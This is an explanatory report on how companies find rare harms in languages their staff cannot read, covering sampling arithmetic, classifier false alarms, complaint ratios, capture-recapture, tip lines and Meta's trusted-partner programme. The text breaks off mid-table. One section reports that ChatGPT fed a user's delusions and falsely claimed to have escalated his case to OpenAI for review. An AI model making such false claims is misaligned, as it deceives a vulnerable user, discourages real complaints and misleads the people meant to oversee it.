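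A company can reduce that risk by sending the outsider a paraphrase without names or places. But a paraphrase of the message from Lagos would probably replace *aboki* with "traders", so the Nigerian reading it would learn only that someone wanted traders to leave a market by Friday.

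## How much must be reviewed to find a rare harm in a small market

A company that has found reviewers for a language must still decide how many conversations they should read. That number depends mostly on how rare the harm is, and the arithmetic is the same as doctors and drug regulators have long used for rare side effects.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has a billion conversations a month, of which 0.1%, or one million, are in a language that nobody at the company reads. In 1 of every 20,000 of these, the chatbot gives somebody in distress the wrong number for a crisis line, which comes to 50 times a month.

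### Random samples

If a share *p* of conversations is harmful, a random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies the same reasoning to side effects in small medical trials. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, *n* has to be about 3/*p*, which is 60,000 conversations in the example. Reviewing them at a minute each would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

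A random sample of a million conversations from all languages would include only about 1,000 in this language, and the chance that any of those contains a wrong crisis number is about 5%. Sampling each language separately can raise that chance without increasing the total sample.

| How the company samples | Conversations examined | In this language | Chance of finding a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all traffic | 1 million | 1,000 | 5% |
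| Equally from 100 languages | 1 million | 10,000 | 39% |
| 60,000 from this language, the rest at random | 1 million | about 61,000 | 95% |
| At random from all traffic | 60 million | 60,000 | 95% |

Sampling each language separately is a form of stratified sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends this method for estimating how much harmful content a platform misses. The overall estimate stays unbiased if the company weights each language's result by that language's share of traffic. The company should also check each language's result, because an average can hide a problem in one language. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the same warning about drugs that affect some groups of patients more than others.

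Measuring how often a harm occurs takes far more reading than finding one case. Wei and colleagues aim for an estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence. For a harm this rare, the sample would have to contain about 96 cases (1.96² ÷ 0.2²). Finding that many would mean reviewing 1.9 million conversations, or nearly two months of all the chatbot's conversations in the language.

Finding nothing in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*: after *n* operations without a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations and find no wrong crisis number, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases a month. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to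 ask how thorough the search was as well as how many patients it covered. Reviewers who don't call or look up the crisis numbers might recognise only 40% of the wrong ones, so they would need to read 150,000 conversations instead of 60,000.

Tests before release have the same limit. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US drug regulator, generally recommends trials with 1,500 people for long-term drugs for conditions that are not life-threatening. It states that some risks are likely to appear only when tens of thousands or even millions of patients use a drug. In the example, 1,500 random test conversations would have about a 7% chance of revealing the wrong number.

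### Searching where the harm is more likely

A company can review fewer conversations if its sample favors those most likely to contain harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this with posts. Software scores each post for risk, and posts with high scores are more likely to enter the daily sample. Pinterest then gives those posts less weight so that they do not distort its estimate. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen only by how often people had seen each post.

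With a tenfold gain, the company in the example would need to review 6,000 conversations instead of 60,000, but only if the risk scores work well in that language.

Pinterest draws one sample a day from the whole site and breaks the results down by country and other categories, which works well for large countries. In the policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe, AI models label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day. A random daily sample of 100,000 conversations would include only 100 in the example's language, so the company in the example would need 600 days to collect 60,000 conversations in that language.

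Knowing the subject of the harm helps much more. Suppose 1 in 500 conversations in the language mentions a crisis line. The company then has 2,000 such conversations a month, and 50 of them, or 1 in 40, contain a wrong number. Reading about 120 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong number and takes two hours instead of six months. This only works if somebody already suspects that crisis numbers are a problem.

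### False alarms

AI models can examine all one million conversations in the language, which removes the need for a sample. The limit is then the number of flags that people have to read. It depends on recall (*r*), the false-alarm rate (*f*, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags) and the rarity of the harm:

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Reviewers have to read 1 ÷ precision flags for each true case. The table gives the results for one month in the example.

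| Recall | False-alarm rate | Wrong numbers flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 45 | 1,000 | 23 |
| 40% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 51 |
| 90% | 1% | 45 | 10,000 | 223 |
| 40% | 1% | 20 | 10,000 | 501 |

Although the classifier in the last row still judges 99% of harmless conversations correctly, its reviewers spend almost 17 hours on each true case at two minutes per flag, compared with about 46 minutes for the classifier in the first row. One person could read all the flags from the better classifier in a week. Reading those from the worse one would occupy two people for the whole month, and they would find fewer than half as many wrong numbers.

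Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 20,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that a positive result becomes less trustworthy as a disease becomes rarer, even when the test itself is no worse. *The First Positive*, an article on medical tests, gives the example of a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, its precision is 100%. With one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, precision falls to 4.9%. Also reducing the test's recall from 100% to 90% lowers precision only slightly further, to 4.5%.

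A company that wants to save its reviewers' time should therefore reduce false alarms first. Recall also matters, because a classifier with 40% recall misses 30 of the 50 people each month, no matter how quickly reviewers check the flags.

Overall accuracy, the share of conversations a classifier judges correctly, hides both problems. Wei and colleagues found that a simple keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate on comments from news sites but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. In the example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.995% accurate.

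An AI judge can check the flags before people see them. If a judge kept 80% of the true cases and 5% of the false alarms from the worst classifier in the table, reviewers would read 516 flags a month, about 32 per true case, instead of 10,020. The company would then find 16 wrong numbers instead of 20. The gain would be smaller if the judge made mistakes on the same phrases as the classifier.

False alarms also distort any estimate based on the number of flags. Even the best classifier in the table flags 0.104% of conversations, about 21 times the true rate of harm. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

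true rate = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

For a very rare harm, the correction works only if the company knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the rate is 0.1% but the company believes it is 0.09%, the formula gives 1 case in 6,200 conversations, more than three times the true frequency. To measure the false-alarm rate that precisely, reviewers would have to label nearly 400,000 harmless conversations in the language.

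### Comparing complaints between languages

A company can use complaints to choose which subject to search for. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effect reports from doctors and patients, because they often do not know how many people took each drug. One solution is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

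A company can compare languages in the same way. Suppose that over four months it receives 300 complaints in the example's language, 12 of them about a wrong crisis number. In all other languages combined, it receives 40,000 complaints, 200 of them about the same problem.

ratio = (12 ÷ 300) ÷ (200 ÷ 40,000) = 4% ÷ 0.5% = 8

The method has a good record with drugs. The EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, applied it to past reports on 191 products to see whether it could have begun investigations sooner. According to PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring*, statistical screening could have detected the problem earlier in about 54% of cases.

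The ratio is 8 in every row of the next table, but the number of complaints behind it, and so the strength of the evidence, differs greatly. The third column gives the chance of at least that many complaints about crisis numbers if their usual share in the language were 0.5%, as it is elsewhere.

| Complaints about a wrong number | All complaints in the language | Chance of this many or more | Adjusted ratio |
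|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | less than 1 in 10 million | 6.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 12% | 2.4 |

A company that compares many languages will see some high ratios by chance. If 100 languages had 25 complaints each and nothing unusual was happening in any of them, about 12 would still have a ratio of at least 8. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes statistical methods that adjust the ratio of observed to expected reports. The last column uses a simple adjustment that adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers before dividing. This barely changes ratios based on many complaints but pulls ratios based on one or two strongly towards 1.

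Even a reliable ratio can change for reasons unrelated to the harm, because it compares shares of complaints. If an outage brought in 2,700 extra complaints in the language, the 12 would be 0.4% of the total and the ratio would fall from 8 to 0.8. If a confusing form stopped people from complaining about their bills, the ratio would rise. A fault that was equally common in every language would produce a ratio of about 1, however many people it harmed.

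Unlike most drug regulators, the company also knows how many conversations took place, so it can calculate complaints per conversation. Complaints about crisis numbers are 60 times as frequent per conversation in this language as elsewhere. This is much higher than the proportional ratio of 8, but part of the difference arises because users of this language complain more in general. The language accounts for 0.7% of all complaints but only 0.1% of traffic. The proportional ratio removes that effect as long as users' greater readiness to complain applies equally to every subject.

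Neither figure shows how many people received a wrong phone number. In the example, 200 people did in four months, and 12 complained. But either figure would justify spending two hours reviewing 120 conversations about crisis lines.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

If two channels find cases independently, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch, tag and release some animals, then catch more and count how many have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how researchers apply the method to diseases by comparing lists of patients.

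Suppose the company's monitoring finds 40 cases of wrong crisis line numbers over the same four months in which a local counselling group finds 30, and 6 cases are on both lists. Monitoring has found a fifth of the group's cases. If it has also found a fifth of all cases, the total is 200, since 40 is a fifth of 200.

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

One of the company's sources found 40 cases and the other found 30, with 6 found by both, so the company knows of 64 different cases (40 + 30 − 6). *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of a Belgian region's disease reports, calculates the unseen cases directly by multiplying the number found only by one source by the number found only by the other, then dividing by the number found by both. For the company, this gives an estimated 136 unseen cases (34 × 24 ÷ 6).

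An estimate that rests on six shared cases is very uncertain. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's formula, which reduces the bias in small samples:

estimated total = (40 + 1) × (30 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 181

The 95% interval runs from about 80 to 281. The company is probably missing cases, but the number missed could be anywhere from 16 to more than 200.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for a sound estimate. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match cases between the lists, the lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on each list. A company will find the last two especially hard to meet.

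If half of the 200 people write in a script that the classifier cannot read, and the counselling group never meets them because it works only in the capital, both channels draw all their cases from the other 100 people. The expected overlap is then 12, and the estimate is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100, which leaves out the 100 people neither channel could reach.

The estimate can also be too high. Users who have told the counselling group may see no reason to complain to the company. If the second channel were user complaints instead of monitoring, and this reduced the overlap from 6 to 3, the estimate would be 400. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both kinds of bias and recommends using at least three sources, because two are not enough to show whether they depend on each other. In a market where the company has no staff, the same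 isolated users are likely to be missing from every channel, so it is usually safer to treat the estimate as a minimum than as a total.

The calculation does not show when its assumptions have failed. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on the actions of AI agents, where the true number was known. With only two logs, whose recording software failed at the same time, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a separate record of what the agents had changed raised this to 269. In simulations with other data, a modest change in which records went missing barely widened the interval, but the interval then missed the true number about four times in five.

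Theodoro also found that estimates could fail when software matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier. The counselling group's cases may arrive as screenshots without an identifier the company could look up in its logs. If the company failed to match three of the six shared cases, its estimate would double from 200 to 400.

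## Complaints from users and public tip lines

Users' complaints can describe what happened after a conversation ended, which chat logs don't record. For example, a log may show a mother thanking a chatbot for advice on her child's fever, but only her complaint would show that the child ended up in hospital. The company will receive that complaint only if she realises that the chatbot was at fault, finds a way to report it in her own language and trusts that reporting is safe. Someone must then read the complaint and decide what to do about it.

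The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, contain eight tests for complaint mechanisms. Four closely match these steps.

| Step | Relevant UN test | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Realise that the system was at fault | None | She blames the illness |
| Find a reporting route | Accessible: the intended users know about it | The link is on an English help page |
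| Use it in her own language | Accessible: people who face barriers get help | She can write in Hausa, but the form's categories are in English |
| Trust that it is safe | Legitimate: users trust it | She fears that the authorities will see her message |
| Get a decision | Predictable and transparent: users know the time frame and hear about progress | She gets an automatic thank-you and nothing more |

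The official commentary on the tests lists barriers including language, illiteracy, cost and fear of reprisals. Under another test, continuous learning, companies should study the patterns and causes of complaints. In the crisis-line example, the company could use the 12 complaints to find the other 188 people who received a wrong number.

Nobody has measured how many users drop out at each step. More chatbot users probably drop out at the first step than at any other. For social media, the best evidence of failure is about the last step, partly because outsiders can test it by filing reports and waiting for an answer.

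### Facebook's answers in Myanmar, 2025 to 2026

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes such a test. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the organisation found 232 Facebook posts it judged to be "actionable" hate speech, meaning that international human rights law would allow or require restrictions on them. It applied the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework for assessing a statement's context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of causing harm. More than half of the posts targeted the Rohingya. Very few called openly for violence, but three-quarters used slurs or mocked people's identity, and 61% accused whole groups of being criminals or a threat.

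The researchers watched each post for a month without intervening. They then reported every post still online, using ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to the organisation. They appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the posts | – | 232 |
| One month without intervention | 132 | 100 |
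| Reports | 3 | 97 |
| Appeals | 13 | 84 |

(The study's own flowchart gives a total of 140 deletions after the reporting stage, but 132 and 3 make 135.)

Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and made no decision on eight. Of the 89 appeals, 13 succeeded, 68 failed and eight got no answer. The median wait was four days for a decision on a report and another six and a half days for a decision on an appeal. The posts stayed online during these waits, and most people who see a post see it soon after publication.

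Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. More than 100 submissions fit this pattern, but the successful reports and appeals did not. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have automatically rejected reports that reached a deadline, perhaps to keep the queue short. It stresses that it cannot establish this, and that batch processing or internal response-time targets could also explain the intervals.

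If Facebook had released all its decisions in batches, the successes should have come at the same intervals as the rejections. But there were only 16 successes, and Facebook might remove a post as soon as a reviewer decides to, while sending rejections on a schedule. If a deadline did cause the rejections, anyone at Facebook who counted rejected reports as false alarms would wrongly conclude that users in Myanmar complain mostly about harmless posts.

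The 3% success rate may not apply to reports of new posts, because the 100 posts had already stayed up for a month in which Facebook's software or other users could have caught them, so they were probably harder cases than most. The cause of the 132 earlier deletions is also unknown, because Facebook displays the same notice whether its software found a post, another user reported it, or the person who posted it took it down.

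The researchers looked for hate speech using keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals from other groups, rather than drawing posts at random, so the results do not show how common hate speech is. They reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the study, which therefore provides little evidence of how Facebook handles direct calls for violence. These limitations do not explain why eight reports and eight appeals received no decision.

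The researchers found 301 such posts on Telegram, a messaging platform, but they could not test it in the same way. Telegram has a button for reporting posts, but it did not tell users whether anyone had reviewed a report, and it had no comparable appeals process.

User reports now account for a larger share of the hate speech that Facebook removes worldwide. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would rely less on software to find violations, except the most serious ones. Human Rights Myanmar compares Facebook's published figures from before and after the change. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, and the share that Facebook found itself fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. Removals that began with a user's report rose only slightly, from about 0.6 million to between 0.65 and 0.85 million.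 Users' share grew mainly because software led to fewer removals, and user reports made up for very little of that drop.

Governments can require faster answers. According to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), platforms in India must now remove unlawful content within three hours of a notice, instead of 36, and resolve sensitive complaints within two hours. But a company without Telugu speakers might meet these deadlines by accepting or rejecting every Telugu complaint, because no one there can read them.

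### Complaints about chatbots

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users give an answer a thumbs-down and add a comment. Users can also write to the company. A thumbs-down works in any language because it needs no words, and a company can compare how often speakers of different languages use it. But it shows only that somebody was dissatisfied, possibly because the answer was too long. A comment can explain the problem, and machine translation now lets a company without local staff understand most comments at least roughly. Users normally don't hear of any decision about their thumbs-down or comment.

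A user who suffers a serious harm has to write to the company, and that can fail even in English. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about 300 hours in 2025 in a conversation with ChatGPT of more than a million words. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

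When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions, it told him it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It repeatedly claimed to have submitted critical flags and said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that these claims were false and that ChatGPT had no means of reporting anything. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and later analysed the whole conversation, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

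A chatbot that falsely claims to have reported a problem can deter the user from complaining, because the user sees little reason to report it again. Brooks still wrote to OpenAI's support team repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. According to Adler, most of the replies were generic or missed the point. They included advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the team responsible for safety.

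Brooks had completed every step that depended on him, in the company's own language. Adler also says OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks excessively, but had not connected them to anything that would trigger a response. OpenAI therefore acted on neither Brooks's complaint nor the signal its software could have provided. It told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

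A company can easily check whether its chatbot misdirects complaints by asking it, in every language it supports, how to report a harmful answer. If the chatbot describes a route that does not exist or promises to pass the message on, complaints about other problems will not reach the company. The company can also search its logs for messages asking the chatbot to report something, which are complaints it has already received.

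### How a tip line works

A tip line is a public number or account to which people forward suspicious content for checking. Fact-checking organisations run many of them on WhatsApp. Because WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipients can read a message, and the company cannot search for harmful ones. It has to rely on somebody who received the message. Most tip lines follow roughly these steps:

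1. A user forwards a text, picture, recording or video. If fact-checkers have already dealt with the same claim, the user gets their answer immediately.
2. Software groups tips that are nearly identical. It turns each picture into a code that changes only slightly when somebody makes a small alteration, and it compares texts by meaning, much as Clio does.
3. Fact-checkers decide what to examine first, for instance by looking at how many people sent the same item or whether WhatsApp has marked it as frequently forwarded.
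4. They compare the claim with reliable sources, publish a verdict and send it to the people who asked.

*Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) studies a WhatsApp tip line that the Indian organisation PROTO ran during the country's 2019 general election. The tip line received 157,995 messages in four months. An earlier version of the study, *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), shows how grouping the text messages made them manageable.

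| Text messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 88,662 |
| Different texts, without exact copies | 37,823 |
| Groups of nearly identical texts | 20,856 |
| Groups with at least five different versions | 559 |
| Of these, groups with a claim that someone could check | 257 |

A fact-checker could read 257 claims in a day or two, though checking them would take much longer. Nobody assessed the smaller groups, which probably contained more claims. Most of the large groups without a checkable claim consisted of advertising or questions about the tip line.

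The researchers compared the tips with messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics to see how early the tips arrived. About half of the images that appeared in both places had reached the public groups first. Among the most widely shared 10% of images, however, about 80% reached the tip line before any of those groups. These images had probably already been circulating in private chats, but the tip line still received them before anyone watching only the public groups could have seen them.

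The tip line received 67% of the images shared more than 100 times in the public groups, but only 23% of the text messages shared that often. By comparison, only 10% of those text messages matched anything that Indian fact-checkers had published in the same period. Three-quarters of the tip line's clusters of images matched nothing in the public groups, so monitoring those groups alone would have missed them.

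Even an immediate and perfectly effective response to every tip would not have stopped most of the spread. The researchers estimate that only about 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the public groups came after someone had sent the item to the tip line. The study also covered a single, heavily advertised tip line during an election, and tips might be fewer and later in a quieter period.

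The main limitation of tip lines for AI companies is that they depend on repeated reports. People submitted one false claim about voting rights 2,121 times, in five languages, which made it easy to rank. A chatbot's wrong answer about a child's medicine would be reported once, if at all, so it would rank at the bottom. Tip lines are therefore far better at revealing AI-made fakes that spread than bad advice given in private chats.

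### Languages, waiting times and unsuitable tips

The 2019 tip line advertised mainly in Hindi and English, and those languages made up 82% of the messages with checkable claims. Telugu made up about 2%, although it is the first language of nearly 7% of Indians. The matching software also worked better in Hindi and English, with an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.73 across all the languages tested. Messages repeating the same Telugu claim were therefore probably more likely to stay split among several small groups, making the claim look less popular than it was.

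*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) examined 580 text messages selected from tips to a group of Indian fact-checking organisations. Fact-checkers had processed the messages between March and May 2021.

| Language | Users | Tips | Average days to a verdict | Tips without a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 237 | 271 | 2.15 | 64% |
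| Hindi | 173 | 199 | 2.98 | 74% |
| Telugu | 61 | 110 | 3.2 | 57% |

Telugu speakers waited about a day longer than English speakers. The small number of Telugu speakers is harder to interpret, because none of the four states that voted that spring has Telugu as its main language.

About two-thirds of the tips ended without a clear verdict, usually because they were out of scope or lacked information. Some people asked for general news or the capital of India. But one person wrote "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious", in Hindi with Latin letters, and the fact-checkers marked that as out of scope too. They marked a message about a hospital's negligence as inconclusive. These decisions make sense for an organisation that verifies claims. For a company trying to learn of harm, those two messages could be the most important in the collection, and it would miss them if it filtered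 out unsuitable tips.

Other tip lines receive even more messages that they cannot use. By 28 February 2026, the fact-check unit of PIB, the Indian government's press office, had received 73,565 queries within its remit and 184,260 outside it. The unit checks only claims about the national government, so a message about a bank's faulty chatbot would fall outside its remit. An AI company that funded a tip line could ask the organisation running it to file such messages separately and, with the sender's permission, pass on those about the company's product.

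### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

One tip line was designed for AI-generated material. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations, launched the Deepfakes Analysis Unit on WhatsApp in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in a national election. Meta announced its support for the project in *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024).

Raina (2024), who heads the unit, describes in *Year of elections* how it handles a tip. A bot guides the user in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. Staff review the recording or video and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit sends the item to outside forensic experts. It then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the item. Twelve media organisations help with translation and with knowledge of regional rumours.

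Requiring three tools to agree reduces false alarms, but it can also widen gaps in detection between languages. *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (Shaikh, 2025) reports that detection tools are not consistent across languages. Suppose a unit uses four tools, each of which detects 90% of fakes in English and 60% in Telugu. If their errors were independent, at least three would agree on about 95% of English fakes but only 48% of Telugu ones. Raina reports that background noise and music also make cloned voices harder to detect, and most of the manipulated videos she describes from the election used artificial speech.

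In its first months the unit reviewed hundreds of recordings and videos. It also sent cases to the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, which banned a series of users who had used its tools to spread misinformation. The tip line gave a distant AI company the help it needed, because somebody in India noticed each fake and people who knew the languages checked it before the company was warned. Raina does not say how many users were banned or how long the bans took.

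The unit has since moved to another coalition, the Trusted Information Alliance, and has continued to find politically sensitive fakes. After India's military operation against Pakistan in 2025, accounts on X spread videos that used AI-cloned voices to attribute false statements to India's military chiefs. Raina told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, that the unit came to expect a fake whenever one of the chiefs made a statement. Some of the cloned voices used Urdu words, a clue that an employee who knew neither Hindi nor Urdu could easily miss. According to BOOM, X suspended many of the accounts or hid them in India after people reported them.

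The unit's collection was ready for public release by March 2026, according to Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026). Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds tools against harmful content, organised the data so that researchers and journalists could study how people make and spread deepfakes. Tattle found some items hard to classify because the detection tools contradicted each other. AI companies could use such a collection to test their detectors on fakes that Indians had encountered.

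### People who do not complain

People who read and write with difficulty can use tip lines more easily than most complaint forms, because they can forward a recording or video without describing it. Fact-checkers in India have chosen WhatsApp partly because rural users already know it. But users still have to learn that the number exists, follow the bot's instructions and understand the report they get back. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit offers four languages, while India's constitution lists 22. People without their own phone may be unable to send a tip without their family seeing it.

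Victims of some harms cannot complain without revealing what they want to hide. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), a study based on interviews in Bengali, describes how a single manipulated image can lead a woman's family to intervene, get her excluded from institutions and do lasting damage to her reputation. To report such an image, she may have to send it to strangers, who also see her phone number if she uses WhatsApp. Similarly, a refugee who complains about a chatbot's advice has to reveal what she asked in private, and perhaps that she has no papers.

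A company can reduce this risk, but not remove it entirely, by accepting complaints without a name or phone number, asking for only the harmful part of a conversation, and telling users in their own language who will read the complaint and when it will be deleted. Anonymous complaints are harder to check, and the company cannot ask the sender what happened next. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that people can flood tip lines with spam or use them to share other people's private information.

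Users' willingness to report harm depends on whether they trust the recipient. A Rohingya user who fears the army will not send evidence to a tip line if he thinks the authorities can read his messages, however good the translation is. A user who has received several identical rejections from Facebook may not report the next post either, and the resulting fall in complaints will look like an improvement.

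Shahi and Hale found no user whose fact-checked tips had gone to more than one organisation, which suggests that each organisation's tip line reached different people. A company that wants to hear from refugees, for example, may therefore gain more by adding a second tip line, run by a group they already trust, than by advertising the first one more widely.

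## Trusted-flagger networks

A reviewer knows nothing about an ordinary user who complains, but a trusted flagger has already convinced the company that its reports deserve priority. It can also explain what a post means in its own country. One such organisation described posts telling readers to go and "kiss" a person, which local people understood as a call to kill him. A machine translation could get every word right and still miss the threat. The organisation said the company took no interest, even when the organisation tried to explain the meaning.

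The company was Meta, and the account comes from Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review of Meta's Trusted Partner programme. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media in 100 countries, has belonged to the programme since at least 2018 and separately receives money from Meta.

### How a report moves through Meta's programme

In February 2023 the programme had 465 member organisations in 122 countries, from small local groups to international human rights organisations. Meta's written answers to Internews describe roughly these steps:

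1. Selection. Meta looks for non-profit organisations that have experience of monitoring social media, represent people at particular risk from harmful content and are independent of direct government control. Its staff check registration records, lawsuits, sanctions lists and press coverage in English and local languages.
2. Training. New partners learn Meta's rules and how to write a report. Since 2022 they have also had a trial period, with a review after three to six months.
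3. A separate queue. Partners send reports from an approved email address or through a tool inside Facebook and Instagram. A team that works around the clock puts possible imminent harm first, and considers whether the country is in crisis or close to an election.
4. Review by specialists. A native speaker helps to assess posts that are not in English, and an expert on misinformation may join. Unclear cases can go to the team that writes Meta's rules.
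5. Feedback. Meta tells the partner what it has done.
6. Changes to policy. If reports reveal a harm that the rules do not cover, Meta can change the rules.

The fourth step still requires an employee or contractor who reads the language. Otherwise, the company would have to accept or reject the partner's interpretation without being able to check it.

Meta's rules call for removing false claims and untraceable rumours if expert partners determine that they are likely to contribute directly to imminent violence. But partners in several countries told Internews that Meta had left up posts falsely accusing activists or journalists of crimes or terrorism. One partner reported posts that falsely linked a man to Islamic State, including one with a doctored photo, and Meta replied that they broke no rule. As in the Meareg case in Ethiopia, Meta acted only after the victim's death, when the partner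 sent it a news report of the murder.

Partners can also warn of a danger that no single post reveals. Meta (2025) reports that partners in Pakistan flagged accusations of blasphemy during the 2024 election period. Such accusations can lead to prosecution or physical attacks in Pakistan, but a reviewer abroad might have taken them for religious arguments. In Venezuela, partners reported attacks on the accounts of journalists and opposition members, and Meta gave such accounts extra protection.

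According to Meta (2026), a 2025 warning from partners in the Democratic Republic of Congo about escalating violence in the east of the country led the company to apply its procedure for major crises. Meta's own staff had been following the conflict since late 2021, so the warning raised the priority of a known danger.

### Flaggers with a legal status in the EU

Meta created its programme voluntarily and can change or close it. Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, gives some flaggers a legal status that platforms must respect.

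| | Meta's Trusted Partners | Trusted flaggers under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the status | Meta | The regulator in the EU country where the organisation is based |
| Required independence | From direct government control | From online platforms |
| What they report | Mainly breaches of Meta's rules | Illegal content |
| What the platform owes them | Whatever Meta has promised | Priority, and a decision without undue delay |
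| Who publishes results | Meta, when it chooses | The flagger, at least once a year |

An organisation in Ethiopia cannot obtain EU trusted-flagger status. An association of Ethiopians in Germany could apply, but its notices would have to concern content that is illegal under EU law or the law of an EU country. That may exclude a rumour that endangers someone in Ethiopia.

The European Commission keeps a public list of organisations with trusted-flagger status. These organisations must report each year how many notices they sent to each company, what kinds of illegal content the notices concerned and what the company did. If a flagger sent 500 notices and platforms acted on 450, its report would show that platforms agreed with 90% of them, but not how much illegal content the flagger had missed. The law also does not require the report to include how long each decision took.

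Platforms have to publish the median time they take to act on notices of illegal content. Meta also includes trusted flaggers' notices in its EU transparency reports. The main problem in interpreting Meta's figures for its own programme is that a median gives little information about the slowest decisions.

The regulator can suspend or withdraw trusted-flagger status from an organization that sends many inaccurate or poorly supported notices. Under Meta's scheme, a partner that loses its access has no regulator to appeal to.

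### The Haitian police station video

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people in Haiti trying to break into a police station cell that held a suspected gang member. Someone shouted "they're already dead", and Meta interpreted another phrase as a call for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported the video 11 days after it appeared. Meta then assessed the risk of violence and removed it eight days later, according to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025).

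If the partner's report was the first signal, Meta took 11 days to learn of the video and another eight to respond. Meta measures its published response times from when a report arrives, so they would cover only the last eight of those 19 days. Even if Meta had responded in 0.87 days, its median for 2024, the video would have stayed online for almost 12 days.

Earlier detection would have required software that could recognise the threat, or someone to see and report the video sooner. Internews found that most countries in the programme had only one or two partners. Training those partners to write better reports might speed up Meta's assessment, but would do little to detect posts that none of them had seen.

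The delay also led the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, to overturn the removal. In December 2023 the Board agreed that the video broke the rules on violence. Removing it on the first day might have prevented violence, but Meta removed it on the nineteenth, and the Board ruled that by then Meta should have left it up as newsworthy.

The Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responds to partners, particularly where it has few tools of its own for finding harmful content. As a result, Meta published its response times in February 2025.

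### Two records of Meta's response times

Internews interviewed or surveyed 24 partners, about 5% of the total, from every major region. Meta used records of cases that partners had submitted. The two sets of results seem to describe different programmes.

| | Internews | Meta |
|---|---|---|
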